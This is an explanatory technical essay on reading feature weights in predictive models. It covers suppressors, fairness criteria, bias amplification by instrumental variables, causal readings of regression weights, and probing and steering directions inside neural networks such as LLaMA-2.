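Suppose Y = 3 and X2 = 2, so X1 = 1 and the output is 3. If something in the world raises X2 to 5, X1 falls to −2 and the output is still 3. If someone only changes the model's input for X2 to 5, X1 stays at 1 and the output rises to 6. The first change corresponds to the cook's in the breakfast example and the second to the clerk's, but without any noise.

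The output depends statistically on X2 when the model leaves X2 out, but not when the model gives X2 a weight of 1. A model that uses X1 alone has an output that varies with Y − X2, which has a correlation of −0.71 with X2 if Y and X2 have equal variances.

Freiesleben and König recommend that every explanation state what is being explained and what is used to explain it, and they list a model's inputs separately from the quantities those inputs measure. In this example, the number in the X2 field affects the output, but the quantity X2 does not.

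They also warn against testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, where models that fit the data equally well can disagree. That warning applies here if Y can only be 1 or −1. X1 + X2 is then 1 or −1 in every real case, so changing the X2 field by 0.5 produces an impossible case. The response to that change describes the formula but not how the model treats any real person.

### One formula in two hiring systems

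The same example matters morally when X2 is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues point out that a non-zero weight on such an attribute in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input.

Suppose an employer predicts applicants' performance ratings, Y, from their test score, X1, and their group, X2, which is 0 for group A and 10 for group B. The two groups are equally large. The model is X1 + X2, so it adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group B. The employer invites every applicant with a predicted rating of at least 75.

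In the first system, the test is biased. Ratings are accurate and normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. But the test contains references that group B knows less well, which lowers each member's score by 10 points. Therefore X1 = Y − X2, and the model adds the lost points back. It invites 31% of each group. If the employer refits the model without the attribute, the best linear prediction is 70 + 0.8 × (X1 − 65). The employer then invites 45% of group A and 13% of group B, although both groups perform equally well.

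In the second system, the ratings are biased. Test scores measure ability accurately and average 70 in both groups, again with a standard deviation of 10. But supervisors give members of group B 10 extra points, so Y = X1 + X2. This is the first equation rearranged, and it leads to the same model. The model now invites 31% of group A and 69% of group B, although the groups are equally able.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have proposed several criteria for such cases. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare the following four:

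- Unawareness: the model does not use the attribute as an input.
- Demographic parity: predictions have the same distribution in both groups.
- Equality of opportunity: people with a good outcome are equally likely to get a favourable prediction in both groups.
- Counterfactual fairness: a person would have received the same prediction as a member of the other group, if everything that the attribute does not influence had stayed the same.

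| Does the model meet the criterion? | Biased test, attribute included | Biased test, attribute deleted | Biased ratings, attribute included | Biased ratings, attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Equality of opportunity | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The result for unawareness is the same in both systems because it depends only on the formula. If the test is biased, deleting the attribute makes the model fail every other criterion. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but don't have more accidents. A linear model that predicts accidents only from whether the car is red is not counterfactually fair. Adding race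 makes it fair, because the weight on race cancels the effect race has on the prediction through the choice of car.

Equality of opportunity gives the wrong result when the ratings are biased, because it assumes they are correct. The model with the attribute predicts every rating perfectly, so it invites everyone with a rating of at least 75. After the employer deletes the attribute and refits the model, it invites half of each group, including everyone in group A with such a rating but only 72% of those in group B. Kusner and colleagues raise the same problem with arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. Making predictions of arrest equally accurate for each group doesn't correct for unequal policing.

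Counterfactual fairness handles both systems well, but it can be disputed. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of a driver with a severe visual impairment. The impairment is a disability and therefore a protected attribute, but it seems fair for an insurer to consider how well the person can drive. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of their criterion that allows some routes of influence and forbids others, but someone still has to decide which to allow.

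Raskutti and colleagues match each criterion to one of their senses of importance, with the model's output in place of the target. Demographic parity corresponds to the marginal sense and counterfactual fairness to the causal sense. The second match is inexact because the causal sense compares whole populations. Kusner and colleagues reject such a comparison because it could balance discrimination against half the people with discrimination in favour of the other half. Effects cancel out in the same way in the staircase example, where the switch changes the light in every house but not the share of houses with the light on.

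### Where weights and the SAP mislead an auditor

In these two systems, a score with the SAP is more useful than the weight. The attribute's score must be zero when the test is biased, and it may be nonzero when the ratings are biased. But the SAP concerns the target, and discrimination concerns the model's output, which can differ from the target if the model is imperfect.

Suppose the test is biased and a badly fitted model uses X1 + 0.5X2. Its output is Y − 0.5X2, which is 5 points too low for everyone in group B. The attribute still has no association with true performance, so the SAP requires a score of zero. An activation pattern would reveal the problem because it uses the covariance between the attribute and the output, but strictly speaking, this would violate the SAP.

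A weight of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose the test and the supervisors both take 10 points from members of group B. The test score then equals the rating, so the best model is simply X1, with zero weight on the attribute. The model meets the standard of unawareness but reproduces the supervisors' bias in full. The weight is zero because correcting for the biased test adds 10 points for members of group B, and matching the biased ratings subtracts 10.

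Real data probably contain such mixtures. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. They assumed that social factors related to race and sex affected all three. Their fair model removed the average differences by race and sex from the two predictors and used what remained. Its root mean squared error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model with all the features and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. If the biased-test system fully described these data, removing the influence of race and sex would not have made the predictions worse. The fair model also needs each student's race and sex, but only to adjust the other inputs.

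An auditor should therefore compare the outputs for the two groups as well as examine the formula. To judge whether a difference is unfair, the auditor also has to know whether the test or the rating is biased.

### The staircase light as an objection to the SAP

The main objection to the SAP is that it denies importance to inputs that matter only in combination, such as the two staircase switches. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) sets the true importance of each XOR input at one half because both are necessary. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) also gives each input one half, but acknowledges that the choice of correct values is subjective.

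Martin and Haufe accept the objection and write that "univariate importance is insufficient". (Their example is the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, which doesn't work as printed, because an input of 0 guarantees a product of 0. It works if the inputs are 1 and −1, and is then XOR in another notation.)

*On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) holds that such cases are rare, and cites the practical success of feature selection methods that ignore XOR as some evidence. This evidence is weak, because a method can select features that predict well and still miss others that would have predicted better. Even if such cases are rare, they matter to geneticists who are looking specifically for interactions.

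Another reply is to limit the claim to cases that call for a feature that is informative alone, such as screening for a disease with a single blood marker. The SAP is the right requirement for that purpose. This reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the claim that discovery and intervention in general presuppose the SAP, since flipping a staircase switch changes the light whether or not the switch's position alone is associated with the light being on.

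Martin and Haufe solve this by basing the requirement on the causal graph, so that a feature must get zero credit if no open path connects it to the target. The path from breakfast is blocked at glucose, so breakfast still gets zero, but each switch has an arrow to the light and can get credit. The two versions of the SAP agree if faithfulness holds, but it does not hold for XOR.

This is the best reply in principle, but no score calculated from data alone can always satisfy it and still give the switches credit.

 

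The earlier example of the encrypted message shows why. Its probabilities are all the same as those for the staircase light, so the two datasets are indistinguishable, but the only path between the key and the message is blocked. The graph-based version therefore requires a score of zero for the key but allows credit for both switches.

Other researchers try to separate the two cases without a graph. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) separates what features contribute jointly through interactions from what they contribute through dependence on each other. The switches are independent, so their joint contribution comes entirely from interaction. In the linear model X1 + X2 = Y, the gain from including X2 comes from its dependence on X1. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) counts both kinds as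 "synergy", which puts switches and suppressors in the same class. The first approach is more informative here, but it would still group the encryption key with the switches, because the key interacts with the encrypted bit and is independent of it.

### What remains of "basing a decision on" a feature

Ordinary language distinguishes the two roles with the expressions "take into account" and "base on". Suppose a teacher knows that one examiner marks every script 10 points too low, and adds 10 points to that examiner's scripts. The teacher takes the examiner's identity into account, but few people would say the teacher bases the grades on it. The adjustment ensures that a student's grade does not depend on who marked the script.

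We could say that a model takes a feature into account if its output changes when the number in that field changes, and that it bases its output on the feature if the output also carries the feature's own information about the target. By these definitions, the diabetes model takes breakfast into account and bases its output on glucose. The hiring model takes group membership into account in both systems, but bases its predictions on it only when the ratings are biased. For the staircase light, it is natural to say that the model bases its output on the pair of switches, since neither switch carries any information alone.

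This usage fits the clear cases, but it doesn't show how to divide a weight that has both roles. In the law school data, race and sex may have helped both to correct the entrance test and to predict biased grades. The share of a weight that belongs to each role depends on how biased the test and the grades are, which we can't learn from the fitted model.

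## When a predictive role can be read as a causal one

Adding an input to a model can improve its predictions while moving another input's weight further from that input's true effect on the target. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't make it safer to read a feature's weight as its effect, as people often do. Under that reading, a weight of 0.5 means that raising the feature by one unit would raise the target by 0.5.

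### A useless drug and generous doctors

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug that does nothing. Sicker patients get higher doses, and some doctors prescribe more generously than others. Let X be the dose, S the doctor's generosity, U the severity of the illness at the first visit, and Y the severity of the symptoms a month later:

X = S + U + e and Y = U

The generosity S, the severity U and the chance variation e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The clinic records everything except U.

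The dose has a variance of 3, and severity accounts for a third of it. A regression of Y on X alone therefore gives the dose a weight of 1/3 and has an R² of 1/3. A model that also includes S can subtract the doctor's generosity from the dose, which leaves X − S = U + e. Severity accounts for half the variance of this difference, so the best prediction is 0.5X − 0.5S, and R² rises to 1/2.

Generosity is a classical suppressor in this example. It has no correlation with the later symptoms, but it makes the dose easier to interpret, since a high dose from a cautious doctor is a stronger sign of serious illness than the same dose from a generous one. The drug has no effect on the symptoms, but someone who reads weights as effects would conclude that each unit makes them 0.33 worse according to the simpler model, and 0.50 worse according to the more accurate one.

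Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, explain why this happens. A treatment varies partly because of the hidden confounder and partly for reasons unrelated to the outcome. This second kind of variation makes the data more like a randomised experiment. Adjusting for S removes some of it, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

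### Suppressors as instruments

Economists would call S an instrumental variable, or instrument, meaning that it influences X, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects Y only through X. Kim used causal discovery algorithms to show that Horst's classical suppressors arise from causal structures equivalent to those of instruments. Two disciplines therefore give opposite advice about the same variable, since psychometricians have long recommended including suppressors in a regression, while researchers in causal inference recommend leaving instruments out. Kim attributes the disagreement to their different goals, because psychometricians want to predict the outcome and causal researchers want to estimate an effect.

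Statisticians had already described the difference in aims. Breiman contrasted a culture that fits simple models with interpretable parameters with one that trains complex models for accuracy, as Zhao and Hastie recount in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019). In *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), Shmueli shows how the aim determines which variables to use. The barrel can help explain a wine's quality, but a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine can't use it.

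Not every instrument is a classical suppressor. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) show in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* that, in a linear model, the covariance between an instrument S and the outcome Y is the effect of S on X multiplied by the effect of X on Y. S is therefore uncorrelated with Y only if X has no effect on Y. If the drug worked, patients of generous doctors would have milder symptoms, and generosity would predict the outcome by itself.

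The table compares the useless drug with one that lowers the symptom score by 0.4 per unit, so that Y = U − 0.4X.

| | Useless drug | Helpful drug |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of one unit | 0 | −0.40 |
| Covariance of generosity and symptoms | 0 | −0.40 |
| Weight of the dose without generosity | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Weight of the dose with generosity | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| R² without generosity | 0.33 | 0.02 |
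| R² with generosity | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Adding generosity makes the helpful drug look harmful, even though the predictions improve greatly. In both columns the weight is too high by 0.33 without generosity and by 0.50 with it. This matches a formula from Cinelli and colleagues, in which adjusting for an instrument divides the bias by 1 minus the share of X's variance that the instrument explains, here 1/3. An instrument that explained 90% of the variance would multiply the bias by ten.

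S gives the right answer if the analyst instead divides its covariance with Y by its covariance with X, which is 1 here. The result is −0.40 for the helpful drug and 0 for the useless one. This works because patients end up with a generous or a cautious doctor by chance. So if S is a valid instrument, its lack of correlation with Y is evidence that X has no effect. An analyst who adds S to the regression and reads X's larger weight as a larger effect draws the opposite conclusion.

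Breakfast has the same role in the glucose example. Adding it to a model with only glucose doubles glucose's weight, from 0.2 to 0.4 on the log-odds scale, although forcing glucose up or down does not change who has diabetes. This example has no hidden confounder, because diabetes itself influences glucose.

Earlier proofs of bias amplification covered only linear models. Ding and colleagues extend the result to a wide class of other models, roughly those in which the instrument and the confounder each affect the treatment in a constant direction and don't interact too strongly. Their numerical examples suggest that the extra bias can be small. In one, the true effect on the risk of the outcome is 5.50 percentage points, and the estimate is 5.74 without adjusting for the instrument and 5.84 with the adjustment. They also give an exception, in which the true effect is 1.50 points and adjustment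 slightly improves the estimate, from 1.73 to 1.72.

Real variables are rarely perfect instruments. Suppose the drug is useless but generous doctors also give worse care, so that Y = U + cS. Generosity is then a confounder, and the usual advice is to adjust for it. The weight of the dose is (1 + c)/3 without generosity and still 0.50 with it. When c is between 0 and 0.5, leaving generosity out gives the better estimate, because adjusting for it removes the confounding by generosity but amplifies the confounding by severity. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns about such near-instruments and notes that they are hard to tell from genuine confounders.

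Researchers can also amplify bias without adding a variable to a regression. Epidemiologists sometimes exclude people who could never have received a treatment. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* points out that if what prevented these people from receiving it is an instrument, excluding them has the same effect as adjusting for the instrument.

### Controls that help, harm or only add precision

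Many researchers add every available variable to a regression in the belief that more control is always better, a belief that Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, disputes. In one of Rohrer's illustrations, people with a college degree earn $1,500 a week and people without one earn $700. The $800 difference is not necessarily the effect of the degree, since intelligence may influence both education and income:

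degree ← intelligence → income

This is a back-door path, a path between the treatment and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. If intelligence also affects school grades, which in turn affect who gets a degree, there is a second back-door path through grades. Adjusting for intelligence blocks both paths, but adjusting for grades alone leaves the first one open.

Cinelli and colleagues work through 18 small graphs to show which controls help. A good set of controls blocks every path that carries a non-causal association, opens no new ones, and leaves the causal paths alone. The table applies this criterion to the effect of a drug dose X on symptoms Y. Its last column shows whether the control Z improves a prediction of Y from X.

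| Control Z | Graph | Estimate of the drug's effect | Better prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity at the first visit | X ← Z → Y | Less bias | Yes |
| Age, if doctors ignore it | Z → Y | No bias, more precise | Yes |
| Generosity, no hidden confounder | Z → X → Y | No bias, less precise | No |
| Generosity, severity unrecorded | Z → X ← U → Y | More bias | Yes |
| Level of the drug in the blood | X → Z → Y | Effect disappears | Yes |
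| Readmission for side effects or symptoms | X → Z ← Y | New bias | Yes |
| Sick leave because of symptoms | Y → Z | New bias, unless the drug has no effect | Yes |

Most of these controls improve the prediction, whether they help or ruin the estimate. The two rows for generosity are a useful exception. If an analyst is sure that generosity affects symptoms only through the dose, and generosity still improves the prediction once the dose is known, something unrecorded must connect the dose and the symptoms.

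Predictive accuracy can help an analyst choose among models that are consistent with the true causal structure. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) examines when the model that predicts best also best estimates an effect, and it supports this use of accuracy. It also notes that adding a collider improves predictions but worsens the estimate, so an analyst cannot use accuracy to determine which structure is true.

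Cinelli and colleagues show that a control variable measured before the treatment can be unsafe and one measured afterwards can be safe, contrary to a common rule. Generosity comes before the dose, but controlling for it can amplify bias. Controlling for some variables that the treatment affects is harmless, provided that they have no other connection with the outcome.

Their example from social networks shows another way that adjusting for an earlier variable can cause bias. Suppose researchers study pairs of friends to learn whether one person's volunteering leads the other to volunteer. Each person's altruism affects how much they volunteer and whether the two become friends, which makes friendship a collider. Even if altruism is uncorrelated in random pairs, it may be correlated in pairs of friends, so one friend's volunteering can predict the other's without any influence between them.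 If friendship also affects volunteering directly, the estimate is biased whether or not the researchers adjust for friendship, and the causal graph alone does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Colliders may also explain a paradox about birth weight. Babies of smokers have a higher death rate than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers have the lower rate. If the mother of a low-weight baby did not smoke, the low weight must have another cause, possibly a birth defect or malnutrition, which can be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only low-weight babies therefore makes smoking look protective.

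Lenz and Sahn (2021), in *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and Without Transparency*, reanalysed observational studies from a leading political science journal. In over 30% of the articles, the main finding was statistically significant only because adding control variables increased the estimated effect. None of these articles disclosed or justified the increase.

An increase of this kind can be legitimate. In the earlier intensive care example, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to the sickest patients, and the correlation between dose and risk was zero. Adjusting for severity reveals the true effect of −0.4. But with the useless drug, adjusting for generosity raises a false effect from 0.33 to 0.50. Lenz and Sahn's finding therefore shows that the conclusions of 30% of the articles depended on a causal assumption about the controls that readers had no chance to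 judge, not that those articles were wrong.

### One regression, several kinds of effect

Even when a regression has the right controls for estimating one effect, its other weights may not measure the same kind of effect. Medical papers usually describe the participants in Table 1 and list all the weights of a regression in Table 2. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) introduced the term for the mistake of reading all these weights as the same kind of effect.

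Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the risk of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke. To estimate the effect of HIV, researchers have to adjust for age and smoking. The weight of HIV is then its total effect on stroke. But the weight of smoking leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely, and the weight of age leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

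A feature with the smallest weight can have the largest total effect, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose all the relationships are linear and the regression for a stroke risk score has weights of 0.4 for HIV, 0.3 for smoking and 0.2 for age. A unit of smoking raises the HIV variable by 0.3, and a unit of age raises smoking by 0.5 and HIV directly by 0.2. The total effect of smoking is then 0.42, with 0.3 direct and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through HIV. The total effect of age is 0.49, with 0.2 direct, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 through HIV alone and 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 through smoking.

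| | Weight in the regression | Total effect | Weight with a hidden cause of smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Smoking | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Age | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.05 |

Age has the smallest weight and the largest total effect. In the last column, an unmeasured variable raises both smoking and the stroke score by one unit and accounts for half of the variation in smoking among people of the same age. The weight of HIV is still correct because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every back-door path from HIV to stroke. The weight of smoking is too high because it includes part of the unmeasured variable's effect. Age appears slightly protective because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured variable, so an older person who smokes as much as a younger one probably has less of that variable.

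No choice of controls fixes this within one model, because a regression adjusts every variable for all the others. Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting separate models for the total effects of other variables. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise concludes that a different exposure generally needs a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* advises researchers who want to estimate one effect not to report the control variables' weights at all. According to *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, however, researchers still commonly publish the weights together.

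Readers can make the same mistake on a larger scale with a list of importance scores, because it ranks every feature in a model. The developer usually chose those features for accuracy, without any particular effect in mind.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

Zhao and Hastie identify a case in which a graph of a black-box model can be read causally. For a model f, the height of the partial dependence plot for X1 at the value x is

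average of f(x, X2) over all values of X2

Pearl's back-door formula for the effect of setting X1 is

E[Y | do(X1 = x)] = average of E[Y | X1 = x, X2] over all values of X2

If the model's output is the expected value of the target given the inputs, the two formulas are the same. But the back-door formula holds only if X1 does not influence any other input and the other inputs block every back-door path from X1 to the target.

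Neither feature of the diabetes model meets these conditions. Breakfast influences glucose, so the plot for breakfast slopes down even though breakfast has no effect on diabetes. The plot for glucose slopes up, but the arrow from diabetes to glucose is a back-door path, and adjusting for breakfast cannot block it. In the earlier example, the drug does lower blood pressure, but the plot for its dose would be flat if the model also included the drug's level in the blood.

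Zhao and Hastie tried the idea on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, focusing on the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air. They assumed that this pollution did not affect any of the other inputs and that those inputs blocked all back-door paths. The other inputs included crime, house size and the share of poorer residents. With three algorithms, prices seemed insensitive to pollution until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then fell. Zhao and Hastie left open whether pollution or something unmeasured caused the fall.

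The assumption about the other inputs may also be wrong. If dirty air drives richer people away, pollution partly determines the share of poorer residents, and the plot leaves out that part of pollution's effect. Zhao and Hastie describe their causal assumptions as subjective judgments and say that such plots can suggest hypotheses but should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

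Even with a correct causal graph, the plot can mislead if the model estimates the expected value poorly, as their analysis of 398 car models shows. They treated acceleration as a result of the other inputs, so the plot could show its effect on fuel economy. All three algorithms gave a much weaker relationship than appears in the raw data, but its direction differed among them.

### Comparing marginal and conditional associations

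Timing can rule out some causal explanations without a full causal graph. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes experiments in which a stimulus comes before the brain activity from those in which a response, such as a hand movement, comes after it. In both cases, the later event cannot have caused the earlier one. If the experimenter also randomises the stimulus, any feature associated with it must be one of its effects.

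An encoding model predicts brain activity from the stimulus or response, and a feature is relevant in it if the feature has a marginal association with that condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from all the brain features together, and relevance in it requires a conditional association. Comparing the two supports more conclusions than either does alone:

| Marginal association | Conditional association | If a randomised stimulus came first | If a response came afterwards |
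|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

A suppressor belongs in the third row. Weichwald and colleagues say that suppressors provide "brain state context", because a decoder uses them to remove variation unrelated to the condition. Other neuroimaging researchers had called them confounds and treated them as a weakness of decoding. We can also learn about the causal structure from a suppressor, because it must influence the other features or share a cause with them.

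The table also shows that a decoder's weights cannot establish whether the stimulus affects a feature without the marginal associations. A feature that the decoder needs may be an effect of the stimulus or only context, and one that it does not need may be an indirect effect or irrelevant. For a linear decoder, the activation pattern provides the marginal associations. If all the variables are normally distributed and the stimulus was randomised, a non-zero entry in the pattern means that the stimulus affects that feature.

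Weichwald and colleagues apply the rules to a published claim that the amygdala improves memory by influencing the hippocampus. If this is right, and the amygdala acts in no other way, amygdala activity should be associated with memory, but not after conditioning on hippocampal activity. The same pattern would occur if the hippocampus influenced both the amygdala and memory, so finding it would show only that the amygdala does not affect memory directly.

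They also recorded EEG from 18 men who were told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They compared the two kinds of model and concluded that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor areas, the visual areas, or both, and only indirectly affected those in some higher areas. The conclusion about the higher areas is weaker because it depends on finding no conditional association, which could also result from too little data.

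All these rules assume faithfulness, so they fail for the staircase light, where the effects balance exactly. The third row would classify each switch as context, not a cause. Exact copies cause a different error. If a stimulus directly affected one feature and a second feature duplicated the first, neither would have a conditional association with the stimulus, so both would count as indirect effects.

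### Predictions that hold in several hospitals

Data from several settings can provide further evidence. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) uses the fact that if a model contains all the direct causes of a target and nothing hidden confounds them, its weights should stay the same when conditions elsewhere in the system change. If an input's weight changes between settings, that is a reason to doubt a causal reading of it.

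Suppose a second hospital also uses the useless drug, but its doctors differ more in generosity, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. In the model that uses only the dose, the dose's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.17, which correctly suggests that the weight is not a causal effect. But in the model that also includes generosity, the dose's weight is 0.50 in both hospitals. That stability would make the second model's estimate look more trustworthy, even though it is further from the drug's true effect of zero. Data from a third hospital that assigned doses by lottery would reveal the error, because the dose's weight there would be zero.

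The invariance method guards against this mistake by identifying an input as a cause only if it belongs to every set of inputs that gives stable predictions. In the first two hospitals, a model with no inputs is also stable, because the symptoms have the same distribution in both. The method would therefore correctly identify no causes here, but it also often misses real causes when the settings don't differ enough.

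### Pneumonia patients with asthma

A medical model can predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous to use for treatment decisions. Zhao and Hastie describe a well-known example from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which rules learned from hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk.

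*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the project aimed to find low-risk patients whom doctors could treat without admitting them. If doctors had relied on a model that rated asthma patients as low risk, they might have sent those patients home without the care that made their risk low. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The researchers had noticed the asthma rule only because the rule-based program was easy to read, and a neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it.

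Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 10% of other patients die with their usual care. An insurer forecasting deaths under the present policy needs P(death | asthma), which is 5%, so a model that predicts 5% is right for this purpose. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), which is 20%. Caruana (2022) makes this distinction about a pneumonia model of this kind, describing it as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model also associated heart disease, chest pain and an obstructed airway with lower risk.

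Unlike the error with the generous doctors, this one doesn't require a hidden confounder. Under the existing policy, having asthma may really lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, but it does so because asthma patients are sent to intensive care, which is what the doctor is about to change. Adding a column for intensive care would not necessarily solve the problem. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, the data contain no asthma patients treated at home, and the model's prediction for them would depend on how it extrapolates from other patients.

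## Directions inside a neural network: reading a concept and changing it

Researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like, whereas they can't rerun a hospital's history to check whether a weight measures an effect. A large language model turns each token (a word or word fragment) of a text into a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer computes a new list from earlier ones. These numbers are called activations. A researcher can look for a pattern in them that correlates with a concept such as truth, then change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

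This kind of test supports a claim about the model. It changes the numbers that the later layers receive but not the text, much as the clerk's edit to the file changed the numbers that the diabetes model received. Pushing the network towards "truth" may make it answer that a false statement is true, but the statement is still false.

### Reading and pushing with two numbers

A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations, which are a list of numbers. To train one, a researcher records the activations for texts with and without the concept and fits a weight to each number. Steering means adding a direction, a list of numbers of the same length, to the activations while the network runs.

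It is tempting to use the probe's weights as the steering direction. If the activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, the best weights for reading are

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Multiplying by the inverse covariance is the step that cancels noise. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, converting these weights into an activation pattern gives back δ, apart from its scale.

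Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with the same statistics as in the second EEG example, but the two classes were true and false statements instead of mental states. Then δ is (3, 0), because only X1 differs on average between the classes. The best weights for reading are proportional to (1, 2). The effect of pushing the activation depends on what the later layers compute from the two numbers.

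| Later layers compute | Effect of a push of length 1 along δ | Effect of a push of length 1 along the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | +1 | +0.45 |
| X1 + 2X2 | +1 | +2.24 |
| X1 − 3X2 | +1 | −2.24 |

In the first row, most of the push along the probe's weights goes into X2, which the later layers don't use. In the second row, the later layers cancel noise exactly as the probe does, and the probe's weights steer more than twice as strongly as δ. The third formula reads truth poorly, though its 23% error rate is better than guessing, and pushing along the probe's weights moves its output in the wrong direction.

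Belrose, writing for the research group EleutherAI, proves a general version of this result. If the network reads the concept linearly, and its reading predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, then pushing along δ raises that reading. Pushing along any other direction would lower some reading of this kind. δ is therefore the safe choice for a researcher who doesn't know the network's own weights, while one who does should push along those instead, as in the second row. The proof guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't cover networks that read the concept nonlinearly.

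### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the two kinds of direction in LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple statements, such as that a city is in a particular country. One kind of probe used logistic regression, and the other, which they call a mass-mean probe, used the difference of means. They applied the inverse-covariance correction to the mass-mean probe only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

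They then tested the directions on a different topic, the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two statements labelled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label. They added each direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it normally does for true ones, or labelled true statements "false" as confidently as it normally does for false ones.

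| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

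The gap in the smaller model is striking because the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the gap is small, and it is reversed for one of the two changes.

The comparison also favours the difference of means. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it raised its own probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. A probe's score rises fastest along its own weights, so logistic regression gets a shorter push. In the two-number example, the push along δ would have length 3 and the push along the probe's weights only 1.34. This difference in length may explain some of logistic regression's weaker results.

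The difference of means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. Among the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the larger model assigned to the text. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, since a model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in". Training on both kinds of statement should cancel much of the difference in probability, and it did improve steering, as the table shows. But when Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that one number is larger than another together with statements that one is smaller, the effect for false statements in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and they could not explain the drop.

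### Timestamps on photographs of skin

Researchers who study image classifiers call such a direction a concept activation vector. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared vectors made from a classifier's weights with vectors made from patterns. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern-based vector is the difference of means. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs so that networks could learn to use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

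This design let them measure the true direction by adding the timestamp to a photograph and recording how the activations changed. That is closer to the cook's change than to the clerk's, because they altered the picture and let everything that depends on it change too. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, and on all three datasets with artificial concepts, the pattern vectors were closer to this true direction than the classifier's weights were. The weights, however, were better at telling images with the concept from images without it.

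Pahde and colleagues then tried to stop the networks from using the timestamp by retraining them with a penalty on any response along the vector. On test images that all carried a timestamp, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern vector, and to at most 60% with any of four kinds of classifier weights. But its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern vector, while it stayed at or above 82% with the classifier weights. The pattern vector, which was the more accurate direction, removed more of the shortcut but apparently also removed something the network needed.

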